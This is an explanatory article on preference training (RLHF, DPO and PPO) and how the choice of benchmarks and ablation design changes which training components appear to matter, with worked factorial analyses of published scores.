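# How the choice of benchmarks changes which parts of preference training seem to matter

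## Preference training and the tests used to judge it

Preference training is a late stage in building a chat assistant, in which a language model learns from comparisons between answers. By this stage, the model has learned to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining, and has usually trained on example answers too. It is then given pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labeled. ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3 all went through some version of this. The stage is best known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although some recipes don't use reinforcement learning and some get their labels from another model instead of people.

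Preference training involves choosing the preference pairs, the training algorithm and a few other parts. Researchers want to know which choice matters most, but their answers depend a good deal on the test they use. A change that raises a model's score on open-ended chat may leave its arithmetic score the same, or vice versa. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how the training works and how each popular test is scored.

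### From example answers to preference pairs

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the classic pipeline as having three phases. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce them. The later phases start from the resulting SFT model, and studies usually report their gains relative to it.

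In the second phase, the SFT model answers each prompt twice and human labelers pick the answer they prefer. Many public datasets are built differently. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) groups them by whether their labels come from paid or volunteer annotators, votes on web forums such as Reddit, or models. The best-known dataset with model-made labels is UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4 scored answers from 17 models on separate aspects such as helpfulness. The version used in that study has 60,908 pairs.

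Developers can use the pairs in two ways. The older method trains a separate scoring model and then applies reinforcement learning, while the newer one trains directly on the pairs.

### The reward model and PPO

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers usually build it from the SFT model, putting a layer that outputs one score where the layer that predicts words used to be. To train it they borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

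$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over that dataset. The score is $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the reward model's adjustable weights. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $\sigma$ of the score difference is the probability that the reward model assigns to the label in the data. If both answers get the same score, that probability is one half and the loss on the pair is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

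Then comes the reinforcement learning. The developers take a set of prompts without any answers, the policy training prompts, and let the model generate its own. The aim is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_\pi,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\mathcal{D}_\pi$ is the set of policy training prompts, so the first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers to them. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model, and is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid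 x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could drift toward answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores mean little, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the usual algorithm for this objective. In the version that Ivison and colleagues ran, each round starts with 64 prompts and one new answer to each. The reward model scores the complete answer, and the score is assigned to the answer's last token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Every token also receives its own KL penalty. Another network, the value model, estimates how much reward an unfinished answer is likely to receive. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that did better than this estimate and lowers the probability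 of the rest, with a cap on how much any single update can count.

### DPO

The objective above has an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimization (DPO) on it. For any reward $r$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

That is the reference model with the probability of high-reward answers turned up. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Finding it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation also runs backwards. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting what remains into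 the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

The symbols are the same as before. Each fraction is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, divided by the probability that the reference model gives it. $\beta$ times the logarithm of that fraction serves as the reward. Training widens the gap in reward between the preferred answer and the rejected one, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

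DPO needs neither a reward model nor fresh answers, which makes it faster. For a 13-billion-parameter model, Ivison and colleagues report that DPO on UltraFeedback took nine hours, while PPO took three days, plus roughly ten hours for the reward model. Generating answers took more than 95 percent of the PPO time. The drawback of DPO is that the model learns only from answers collected beforehand, often from other models, and never from its own current mistakes.

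A researcher can swap four components of preference training: the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the policy training prompts. Only PPO and similar algorithms use the last two, so a study that uses only DPO cannot show whether they matter.

### Scores from an LLM judge

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so chat-preference benchmarks use an LLM judge, a second language model that picks the better of two answers.

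In AlpacaEval, the model under test and a baseline model answer the same fixed list of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge model outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. In the version that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge.

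AlpacaEval 1 reports the plain win rate. LLM judges tend to favour long answers, however, and the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 tries to remove that effect with a regression. For each tested model $m$ and instruction $x$, it fits the log-odds of a win as

$$a_m + b_m\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{s}\Big)+c_m d_x$$

where $a_m$ is the model's general strength against the baseline, $\Delta\text{length}$ the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ the typical size of such differences, $b_m$ the advantage that length brings, $d_x$ the difficulty of the instruction and $c_m$ the model's sensitivity to difficulty. The $\tanh$ flattens out, so that extra length brings less and less. The corrected win rate is what the formula predicts with the length term at zero. The correction works, though not completely. When Dubois and colleagues asked a GPT-4 Turbo model for concise or for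 detailed answers, its plain win rate ran from 22.9 to 64.3 percent, and its corrected one still moved from 41.9 to 51.6.

A win rate can be interpreted only if the opponent, the judge and any correction applied to the score are known. For example, the SFT model in the study by Ivison and colleagues, the Allen Institute for AI's 13-billion-parameter TÜLU 2, scores 78.9 on AlpacaEval 1 and 5.0 on AlpacaEval 2.

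MT-Bench is smaller and covers conversation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories including roleplay and coding, each with a follow-up. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge can compare two models' answers or grade a single answer. Grading single answers is simpler when there are many models to rank, but it can miss small differences, and the grades may shift if the judge model changes. GPT-4's verdicts matched human votes more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

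Arena-Hard uses 500 hard prompts selected from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. According to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), GPT-4 compares the tested model's answer with one from a different version of GPT-4. The judge is instructed to write its own answer before comparing the two, as described in *JudgeBench* (2024).

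### Scores from classifiers, answer keys and unit tests

Tests of truthfulness and safety also use models as graders, but for a narrower task. The details vary between studies, and those given here follow Ivison and colleagues unless another source is named.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common human falsehoods. One trained classifier checks whether each answer is true and another checks whether it is informative. The score is the share of answers that pass both checks. The second check keeps a model from scoring well by giving only noncommittal answers. ToxiGen consists of prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups, and its score is the share of continuations that a classifier labels toxic. Lower ToxiGen scores are better, so they have to be inverted before they are averaged with scores from other tests.

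XSTest measures how often a model answers unsafe prompts or refuses harmless ones, using 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them. GPT-4 decides whether each response is a refusal. The score is F1, which combines the share of refusals that were warranted with the share of unsafe prompts that the model refused. A useless model that refused everything would get 44 percent on the first and 100 percent on the second, for an F1 of about 62 out of 100. That baseline matters when interpreting high safety scores.

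The remaining tests are verifiable benchmarks, on which a program can check the answer. IFEval's prompts set constraints such as a minimum of 400 words, and a response passes only if it meets all of them. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 school-level word problems. The model sees eight worked examples and reasons step by step, and the program takes the last number in the response as the answer. BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, works similarly with three examples, but its program takes the word after "So the answer is".

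MATH contains 5,000 competition-level test problems. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) scored it by exact match on the final answer after four worked examples. The same study shows that scores can depend heavily on the rule for finding an answer in the text. Before any further training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model got 62.9 percent on GSM8K when the program searched flexibly for the number and 10.69 percent when it accepted only the expected format. A gain on GSM8K can therefore come from better arithmetic or from answers that follow the format more closely, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

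HumanEval+ has models write short programs and runs them against more unit tests than the original HumanEval did. Ivison and colleagues report pass@10, a lenient measure that counts a problem as solved if at least one of ten attempts passes. Their SFT model averages 45.1 across HumanEval+ and a sister test, MBPP+, with ten attempts per problem, and 28.7 with one.

MMLU is the simplest of the tests. It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. The model writes almost nothing, so a change in its style has little effect on the score.

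### Old tests, small models

Several of these benchmarks no longer separate the strongest systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and compared the gap between the first and fifth models on each leaderboard with the noise expected in that gap. By that measure, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent. The paper's noise estimate errs on the high side because it treats 500 problems as if they were about 22, but the ordinary formula gives a standard error of roughly 0.7 points for that gap, so a one-point lead could still be due to chance. The paper rated TruthfulQA as moderately saturated and BIG-Bench Hard as unsaturated.

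MMLU, like MATH-500, is now saturated. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) notes that frontier models routinely exceed 90 percent on MMLU. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists no score on either test for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, though developers may omit scores for reasons other than saturation.

Controlled studies of preference training still use these tests, with some justification. To compare components, researchers have to train the same model many times, which is practical only with small open models, and those score well below the maximum. Li's 1.5-billion-parameter models score around 27 percent on MATH, and the TÜLU 2 SFT model scores 46.0 on GSM8K and 55.4 on MMLU. The tests can therefore still be used to compare models at this level, even though the strongest models score near the maximum.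 However, the findings come from models far weaker than the ones most people now use.

### What it means for a component to matter

Suppose a researcher changes one component $c$ from level $a$ to level $b$, say from one preference dataset to another, and keeps the rest of the training as it was. The component's apparent importance on a test $T$ is the resulting change in score:

$$\Delta_c(a\to b;\,T)=S_T(b,\text{rest})-S_T(a,\text{rest})$$

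$S_T$ is the trained model's score on $T$, and "rest" stands for the levels of all the other components. The importance is merely apparent, because the researcher chooses everything in the brackets. Data will look important if the researcher replaces a terrible dataset with a good one, but may not if both datasets are good. The levels of the other components also matter, because one component's effect can depend on the level of another.

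$T$ can also be a whole evaluation suite, in which case the result depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Ivison and colleagues average 11 benchmarks within six categories and then average the categories. TruthfulQA is alone in its category and counts for a sixth of the total, while AlpacaEval 2 shares instruction following with two other tests and counts for an eighteenth. The grouping, rather than anything about the models, therefore makes one point on TruthfulQA worth three on AlpacaEval 2.

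"Unpacking DPO and PPO" ranks preference data as the most important component overall, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts. On mathematics, however, it reports gains of up to 5 percent from larger reward models and up to 2.5 percent from using PPO instead of DPO, which would put the reward model ahead of the algorithm. These figures are best cases, not averages, so they are only weak evidence of a different order. The question is how much each score changes when a single component changes, and whether the components rank in the same order on every test.

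## What an ablation measures when components interact

In an ablation, researchers change or remove one part of a system and see how the results change. The quantity $\Delta_c$ above describes one such change, with the rest of the training held fixed. But if PPO beats DPO by four points on one dataset and by less than two on another, researchers can't state the effect of PPO without naming the dataset. Designers of agricultural trials faced the same problem long ago, and their methods also apply to language models.

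### Main effects and interactions

Suppose researchers train models on several preference datasets with several algorithms, covering every combination. On any one benchmark, they can write the score of the $r$-th model trained on dataset $i$ with algorithm $j$ as

$$Y_{ijr}=\mu+D_i+A_j+(DA)_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ijr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean score over all combinations. The main effect $D_i$ is how far dataset $i$ moves the score from that mean, averaged over the algorithms, and $A_j$ is the same for algorithm $j$, averaged over the datasets. The interaction $(DA)_{ij}$, which is a single symbol and not a product, is whatever the combination adds or takes away beyond those two effects. The noise $\varepsilon_{ijr}$ is the variation in score due to the random seed used in training and the choice of test questions.

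*Multi-Factor Experiments*, a set of lecture notes on experimental design, applies the same equation to corn. More fertilizer raises the yield of a basic variety from 10 to 12 and that of an improved variety from 14 to 18. Fertilizer and variety interact, because the increase is 2 for the basic variety and 4 for the improved one.

With two datasets and two algorithms there are only four average scores, $y_{11}$, $y_{12}$, $y_{21}$ and $y_{22}$, where the first index is the dataset and the second the algorithm. The effects are then

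$$\begin{aligned}\text{data}&=\tfrac12\big[(y_{21}-y_{11})+(y_{22}-y_{12})\big]\\ \text{algorithm}&=\tfrac12\big[(y_{12}-y_{11})+(y_{22}-y_{21})\big]\\ \text{interaction}&=\tfrac12\big[(y_{22}-y_{21})-(y_{12}-y_{11})\big]\end{aligned}$$

The factor of one half in the last line is a convention that defines the interaction as half the difference between the algorithm's effects on the two datasets. Course notes from Purdue University use the same convention.

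### StackExchange or HH-RLHF, DPO or PPO

Ivison and colleagues published scores for an example of this kind. Two of their datasets were StackExchange, built from votes on question-and-answer sites, and HH-RLHF, in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They cut each dataset to 60,908 pairs and trained the same SFT model on each one, once with DPO and once with PPO. The last three columns of the table are calculated from their published scores. A positive data effect means HH-RLHF scored higher, and a positive algorithm effect means PPO scored higher.

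| Category | StackExchange, DPO | StackExchange, PPO | HH-RLHF, DPO | HH-RLHF, PPO | Data effect | Algorithm effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 42.4 | 46.4 | 44.2 | 45.9 | +0.65 | +2.85 | −1.15 |
| Truthfulness | 56.2 | 54.2 | 60.0 | 58.0 | +3.8 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Safety | 92.0 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.8 | +0.8 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

On coding, the algorithm has more than four times the effect of the data. On truthfulness, the data has nearly twice the effect of the algorithm, and PPO lowers the score instead of raising it. A main effect of zero can hide two opposite effects, as in the safety row, where PPO is 0.6 points better than DPO on one dataset and 0.6 points worse on the other. Gaps that small are probably noise, though.

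We can't tell from the table how much of the rest is noise. The table has only one score per combination, and an equation with a mean, two main effects and an interaction fits any four numbers perfectly, which leaves nothing from which to estimate $\varepsilon$. The zero interaction for truthfulness may be due to chance.

The size of the test gives a rough estimate of the noise in a score. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked this formula against repeated resampling on three classification tasks and found a good match. For TruthfulQA's 817 questions, it gives about 1.7 points, both for a single score and for a main effect computed from four scores. The real figure for the main effect could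 be lower, because all four models answered the same questions, or higher, because retraining adds noise. By this estimate, the data effect of 3.8 is probably real, while the algorithm effect of −2.0 could easily be chance.

### One component at a time

Many ablations don't train all four combinations. Researchers pick a default recipe, change only the data, then go back to the default and change only the algorithm. Each effect measured in this one-at-a-time ablation is the main effect plus or minus the interaction. In the coding row, the measured algorithm effect is 2.85 + 1.15 = 4.0 if the default dataset is StackExchange and 2.85 − 1.15 = 1.7 if it is HH-RLHF.

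The default configuration can even affect which component seems to matter more. A researcher who starts from StackExchange and DPO would find that changing the algorithm moves the coding score by 4.0 points and changing the data moves it by 1.8, and would conclude that the algorithm matters more. A researcher who starts from HH-RLHF and DPO would find changes of 1.7 and 1.8 points, and would conclude that the two matter about equally.

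Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, make the same objection to the usual way of studying hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. Developers who vary one setting at a time learn how it performs with the others fixed at one set of values, but they want to know how it performs in general.

*Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four on/off features in a system that looks up documents before answering. One feature raised answer quality by 0.29 on its own but by only about 0.06 when a second feature was on, so testing it alone would have overstated its value alongside the second feature almost fivefold. However, factorial experiments estimate many interactions, and some can appear real by chance. This experiment produced eleven interaction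 terms, and only this one had a 95 percent confidence interval that excluded zero. If the terms were independent and there were no real interactions, there would still be a 43 percent chance of at least one such result. The paper therefore calls the overlap between the two features suggestive, and the overlap shrank when other LLM judges scored the answers.

One-at-a-time studies are useful to a developer who is committed to one recipe, because they measure what a change would do to that recipe. Such a developer doesn't need the change's average effect over recipes nobody will use. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends one-at-a-time sweeps as a first step when there are many settings and little time, but warns that they can't find an improvement that appears only when two settings change together.

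### The cost of testing every combination

The obvious argument against a factorial ablation is that it requires many training runs. Four components with two levels each need $2^4=16$ runs, compared with five for a one-at-a-time study. With three levels each, a factorial ablation needs 81.

The extra runs in a factorial ablation make its estimates more precise, because every run contributes to the estimate of every main effect. *Optimizing cognitive-behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorder*, the protocol of a clinical trial with four optional treatment components, explains that researchers estimate each component's effect by comparing the eight conditions that include it with the eight that don't. If a single run has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two averages of eight has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/8}=0.5\sigma$. In the five-run study, each difference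 has a standard error of about $1.4\sigma$, and matching the factorial ablation's precision would take eight runs of each recipe, or 40 in all.

Another compromise is to test only some of the combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used eight of the 16 combinations of four features, chosen so that no main effect is mixed up with a two-way interaction. However, the two-way interactions are mixed up with each other in pairs, so an apparent interaction between the first two features might really be one between the other two.

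Preference training adds a problem that neither design solves. DPO uses no reward model or policy training prompts, so researchers can't test it with different ones. Any comparison of PPO with DPO therefore compares DPO with PPO plus a particular reward model and set of prompts. When Ivison and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, PPO beat DPO by 1.2 points overall with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and by 1.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Both numbers are the effect of the algorithm, but they were measured with different sizes of a reward model that only PPO uses.

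### The benchmark as another factor

The equation so far describes one benchmark. To describe several, researchers can add the benchmark $k$ as a third factor:

$$Y_{ijkr}=\mu+D_i+A_j+B_k+(DA)_{ij}+(DB)_{ik}+(AB)_{jk}+(DAB)_{ijk}+\varepsilon_{ijkr}$$

$B_k$ only reflects that some tests are easier than others. The interactions of data with benchmark, $(DB)_{ik}$, and of algorithm with benchmark, $(AB)_{jk}$, are the terms that matter here. Someone who says that the algorithm matters for coding but the data matters for truthfulness is making a claim about these two terms. The last term, $(DAB)_{ijk}$, allows the interaction between data and algorithm to differ from test to test, as it seems to do in the table above.

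Averaging the benchmarks hides these terms. Across coding and truthfulness, the average algorithm effect is $(2.85-2.0)/2\approx0.4$ points and the average data effect is $(0.65+3.8)/2\approx2.2$. The algorithm then looks almost irrelevant, even though it changes the score by at least two points on each test.

Hutter and colleagues demonstrate this more cleanly, because their runs covered a whole grid of settings. They used functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA), which splits the variance $V$ of a score across all combinations of settings into a part $V_U$ for each setting or group of settings $U$. The importance of $U$ is its share, $F_U=V_U/V$. They analyzed 288 versions of an algorithm that sorts documents by topic, produced by varying three settings. For perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, the most important setting was the batch size, the number of documents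 processed at once, which accounted for 65 percent of the variance. For running time, batch size accounted for only 21 percent, while the rate at which the algorithm forgets old information accounted for 54 percent. The most important setting changed with the measured outcome, even though both analyses used the same grid.

Interactions with the benchmark are large in evaluations of language models too. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes the variance in results on reasoning tasks mainly to interactions between system and benchmark, the difficulty of individual questions, and interactions between system and question. It attributes only about 1 percent to differences between repeated runs. Those runs used finished systems, though, and retraining a model could easily add more noise than asking it the same question twice.

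All such comparisons are limited because a point on TruthfulQA isn't equivalent to a point on a coding test. An effect of 4 points on one test and 2 on another might become equal if both tests used a different scale, such as log-odds. But if PPO raises one score and lowers another, the two effects will have opposite signs on any scale that keeps higher scores higher.

### Importance depends on the levels

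One or two bad datasets can make the choice of data seem much more important for safety than it otherwise would. Ivison and colleagues trained models with DPO on 14 datasets, and the models' safety scores ranged from 58.1 to 93.1, a difference of 35.0 points. Without the two datasets from Chatbot Arena, the range is 3.6 points. With only the 2023 version added back, it is 25.8.

Even without bad datasets, the range of scores across 14 datasets can't be fairly compared with the difference between two algorithms. For numbers drawn at random from the same normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 14 is about three times the expected gap between two. Data would therefore look about three times as important as the algorithm even if a typical dataset and a typical algorithm moved the score by the same amount.

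Shares of variance don't fix this by themselves. Suppose researchers train one model for each combination of 14 datasets and two algorithms, and neither component has any effect. Because of noise, data would still account for an average of 13/27 (48 percent) of the variance and the algorithm for 1/27 (4 percent). A corrected measure, $\omega^2$, subtracts the amount expected from noise. *SafetyRepro* (2026), a study of unstable rankings on alignment benchmarks, uses raw shares to divide up all the variance but uses $\omega^2$ to estimate how much each factor explains alone.

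Importance may also mean something different to a developer who already has a decent recipe. For the optimization program CPLEX on one set of problems, Hutter and colleagues found that the main effects of single settings explained 55 percent of the variance in performance. When they counted only improvements over the default settings, the figure fell to 5 percent. Much of the original variance came from settings where changing the default could hurt performance but not improve it. The Chatbot Arena result is similar in that the choice of dataset can greatly damage safety, but the best dataset was only 1.3 points above the SFT model.

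The sign of the data effect in the worked example depends on whether a level means a source of data or a fixed amount from that source. "StackExchange" there means 60,908 pairs from StackExchange, and with the reduced datasets, the StackExchange DPO model scored 3.8 points lower on truthfulness than the HH-RLHF one. With the full datasets (500,000 pairs for StackExchange and 158,530 for HH-RLHF), it scored 1.8 points higher, at 67.4 against 65.6.

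The zero interaction in the table is just as fragile. On UltraFeedback, PPO beats DPO in truthfulness by 2.2 points. If UltraFeedback replaces HH-RLHF, the interaction grows from 0 to 2.1, the main effect of the algorithm changes from −2.0 to 0.1, and the data effect rises from 3.8 to 15.2.

Whether an effect counts as an interaction depends partly on how the factors are defined. *The marginality principle revisited* recounts an old exchange in which the statistician Dennis Lindley showed that relabeling factor levels can turn a main effect into an interaction and back. His colleague John Nelder replied that such relabeling may make no practical sense, but in preference training it sometimes does. Suppose two reward models, one trained on chat and one on mathematics, are each used with both chat and mathematics prompts. If performance is good only when the reward model and prompts match,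 neither has a main effect. But a researcher who defined the factor as "matched or mismatched" would report a large main effect.

### Fixed and random levels

How an analysis treats the levels it tests determines whether its result extends beyond them. Levels are fixed if the researchers care about exactly those levels, as they usually do with PPO and DPO, and random if they stand in for a larger population, as when five datasets represent preference datasets in general. An analysis can contain both, as when *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) treats the base model and the dataset as fixed but gives each pair of representations it compares a random offset.

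Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on five datasets, and PPO led on coding by 4.0, 0.5, 1.7, 6.6 and 1.8 points, an average of 2.9. For someone interested only in those five datasets, the uncertainty comes from noise in training and testing. For someone about to use a sixth, the spread among the five also matters. A standard 95 percent interval based on that spread runs from −0.1 to 5.9 points for coding, and from −7.0 to 2.0 for truthfulness, where PPO trailed by an average of 2.5 points. Both intervals include zero. The interval for the overall average just excludes it, which is consistent with the significant advantage that the researchers report. Even these intervals are optimistic, because the researchers picked most of the five datasets for their good results rather than sampling at random.

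Benchmarks can also be treated as random levels if the goal is to draw conclusions about truthfulness or safety in general, but this requires more benchmarks than most studies have. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks and estimated the reliability of a combined score on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.879, which covers most of the scale.

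### Reversal or attenuation

Two benchmarks can rank the same choices differently for two reasons. One is rank reversal, where one choice really is better on the first benchmark and worse on the second. The other is attenuation, where the second benchmark barely distinguishes the choices, so their order on it is due to noise.

The 14 datasets include a pair whose order reverses between benchmarks, probably because of noise. The model trained on the better version of UltraFeedback scored 12.6 points higher on truthfulness than the one trained on the 2024 Chatbot Arena data, but 0.4 points lower on MMLU. All 14 models were within a point of each other on MMLU, and when two models are equally good at a test, noise alone will put them in the opposite order from another test half the time. The MMLU result therefore doesn't show that Chatbot Arena teaches facts better.

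PPO's effect with Nectar, another of the five datasets, is a better candidate for a reversal. PPO scored 6.6 points above DPO on coding and 8.0 below it on truthfulness. The truthfulness gap is more than three times the standard error that 817 questions would produce. With UltraFeedback, though, PPO was ahead on both. If retraining reproduces the Nectar result, the reversal depends on the dataset, which is the effect that the three-way term $(DAB)_{ijk}$ represents.

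A genuine reversal often has an identifiable cause. Hutter and colleagues describe a program for solving logic problems. Its developer had to choose the order in which it considered variables, and one unconventional option was the order in which they were created. The unconventional options as a group did poorly on hardware verification problems, but this one was clearly the best on software verification problems. The developer then realized that the software problems were written so that the important variables came first.

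Single training runs can't reliably show whether an effect reverses or only weakens. In simulations based on five machine-learning tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues found that comparing one run of each method produced false positives about 10 percent of the time and missed about 75 percent of the meaningful differences. The tasks were much smaller than preference training, so the exact rates may not carry over. But if single runs miss most real differences in preference training too, a component that seems to matter on only one of two benchmarks may well matter on both.

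They recommend repeating the training and counting how often one method beats the other. A method counts as better if it wins more than half the time, even allowing for uncertainty, and its win rate could plausibly reach 75 percent. In the same simulations, this rule gave about 5 percent false positives and 30 percent misses. The repeats also have to vary other things besides the random starting weights. Even on the task where varying only those weights helped most, a large number of runs was about as informative as two runs in which everything varied. A reversal would require one method to pass this test on one benchmark and its rival to pass it on the other.

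Showing that a component has no effect on a benchmark takes a separate test, because a difference that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect an effect. Gringras decided in advance to call an effect negligible only if the data ruled out anything larger than 2 percentage points in either direction. Two scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model and manage its calls, passed this test with average effects of −0.8 points. A change of question format had a nonsignificant effect of −1.0 points on a test of factual recall, but Gringras did not claim that it was negligible. An average can also hide large opposite effects. Under a third scaffold, which splits each question among several calls, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same questions, for an average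 gain of one point.

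## A controlled comparison of data and algorithm on the same tests

Ivison and colleagues are the source of the common view that preference data matters most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts. Other writers now shorten it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference-training methods, reduces it to an 8 percent improvement from better data and a 2.5 percent improvement from using PPO instead of DPO. Both figures come from the original study, but they are maximum gains on different tests, measured from different baselines. The study's tables allow a fairer comparison, in which data still usually comes first, though not on coding.

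### Where the ordering comes from

The main experiments all started from the 13-billion-parameter TÜLU 2 SFT model and used the same 11 benchmarks in six categories. The researchers first trained models with DPO on 14 preference datasets. They then ran both DPO and PPO on five of those datasets, a factorial ablation of data and algorithm. Next, they kept PPO and tried four reward models with the prompts from UltraFeedback, the best dataset. Finally, they changed the policy training prompts. No step tested combinations of all four components (data, algorithm, reward model and policy training prompts).

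According to the abstract, good preference data brought gains of up to 8 points in instruction following and truthfulness, while PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general domains. The 8-point figure compares a model trained on good preference data with the SFT model, which had no preference training, while the 2.5-point figure compares two models that both had it. Measured from the SFT model, PPO with UltraFeedback gains 10.2 points in instruction following and 14.9 in truthfulness, but these gains include the effect of the data, so they don't show that the algorithm matters more.

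Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the study, presented the results as a series of steps in the *RLHF roundup* in his newsletter, Interconnects. Starting from the SFT model, DPO on the HH-RLHF dataset adds 1.3 points to the overall average, switching to UltraFeedback adds 2.9, and switching to PPO adds 1.2. The size of each step depends on the order. When both datasets have the same number of pairs, replacing HH-RLHF with UltraFeedback under DPO adds 3.2 points, and PPO then adds 1.2. If PPO comes first, it adds only 0.1, and UltraFeedback then adds 4.3. Changing the dataset adds more than changing the algorithm in either order, but the algorithm's share of the total gain falls from more than a quarter to almost nothing when PPO comes first.

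### Ten models, six categories

The five datasets and two algorithms give ten models. PPO's reward model and prompts came from the same pairs that DPO trained on, so both algorithms learned from the same labels. Each dataset has 60,908 pairs, except the 2023 Chatbot Arena data, which has 20,465.

The table below comes from their published scores. A PPO effect is the PPO model's score minus the DPO model's score on the same dataset. A dataset's mean is the average of its DPO and PPO scores.

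| Category | Average PPO effect | Lowest and highest PPO effect | Range of dataset means | Average gap between two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +1.3 | −1.0, +5.4 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Coding | +2.9 | +0.5, +6.6 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Safety | +2.3 | −0.7, +12.1 | 19.8 | 8.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | −8.0, +2.2 | 15.2 | 7.5 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 | −1.1, +1.6 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Factuality | −0.1 | −0.4, +0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
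| Overall | +0.7 | +0.1, +1.2 | 6.3 | 2.8 |

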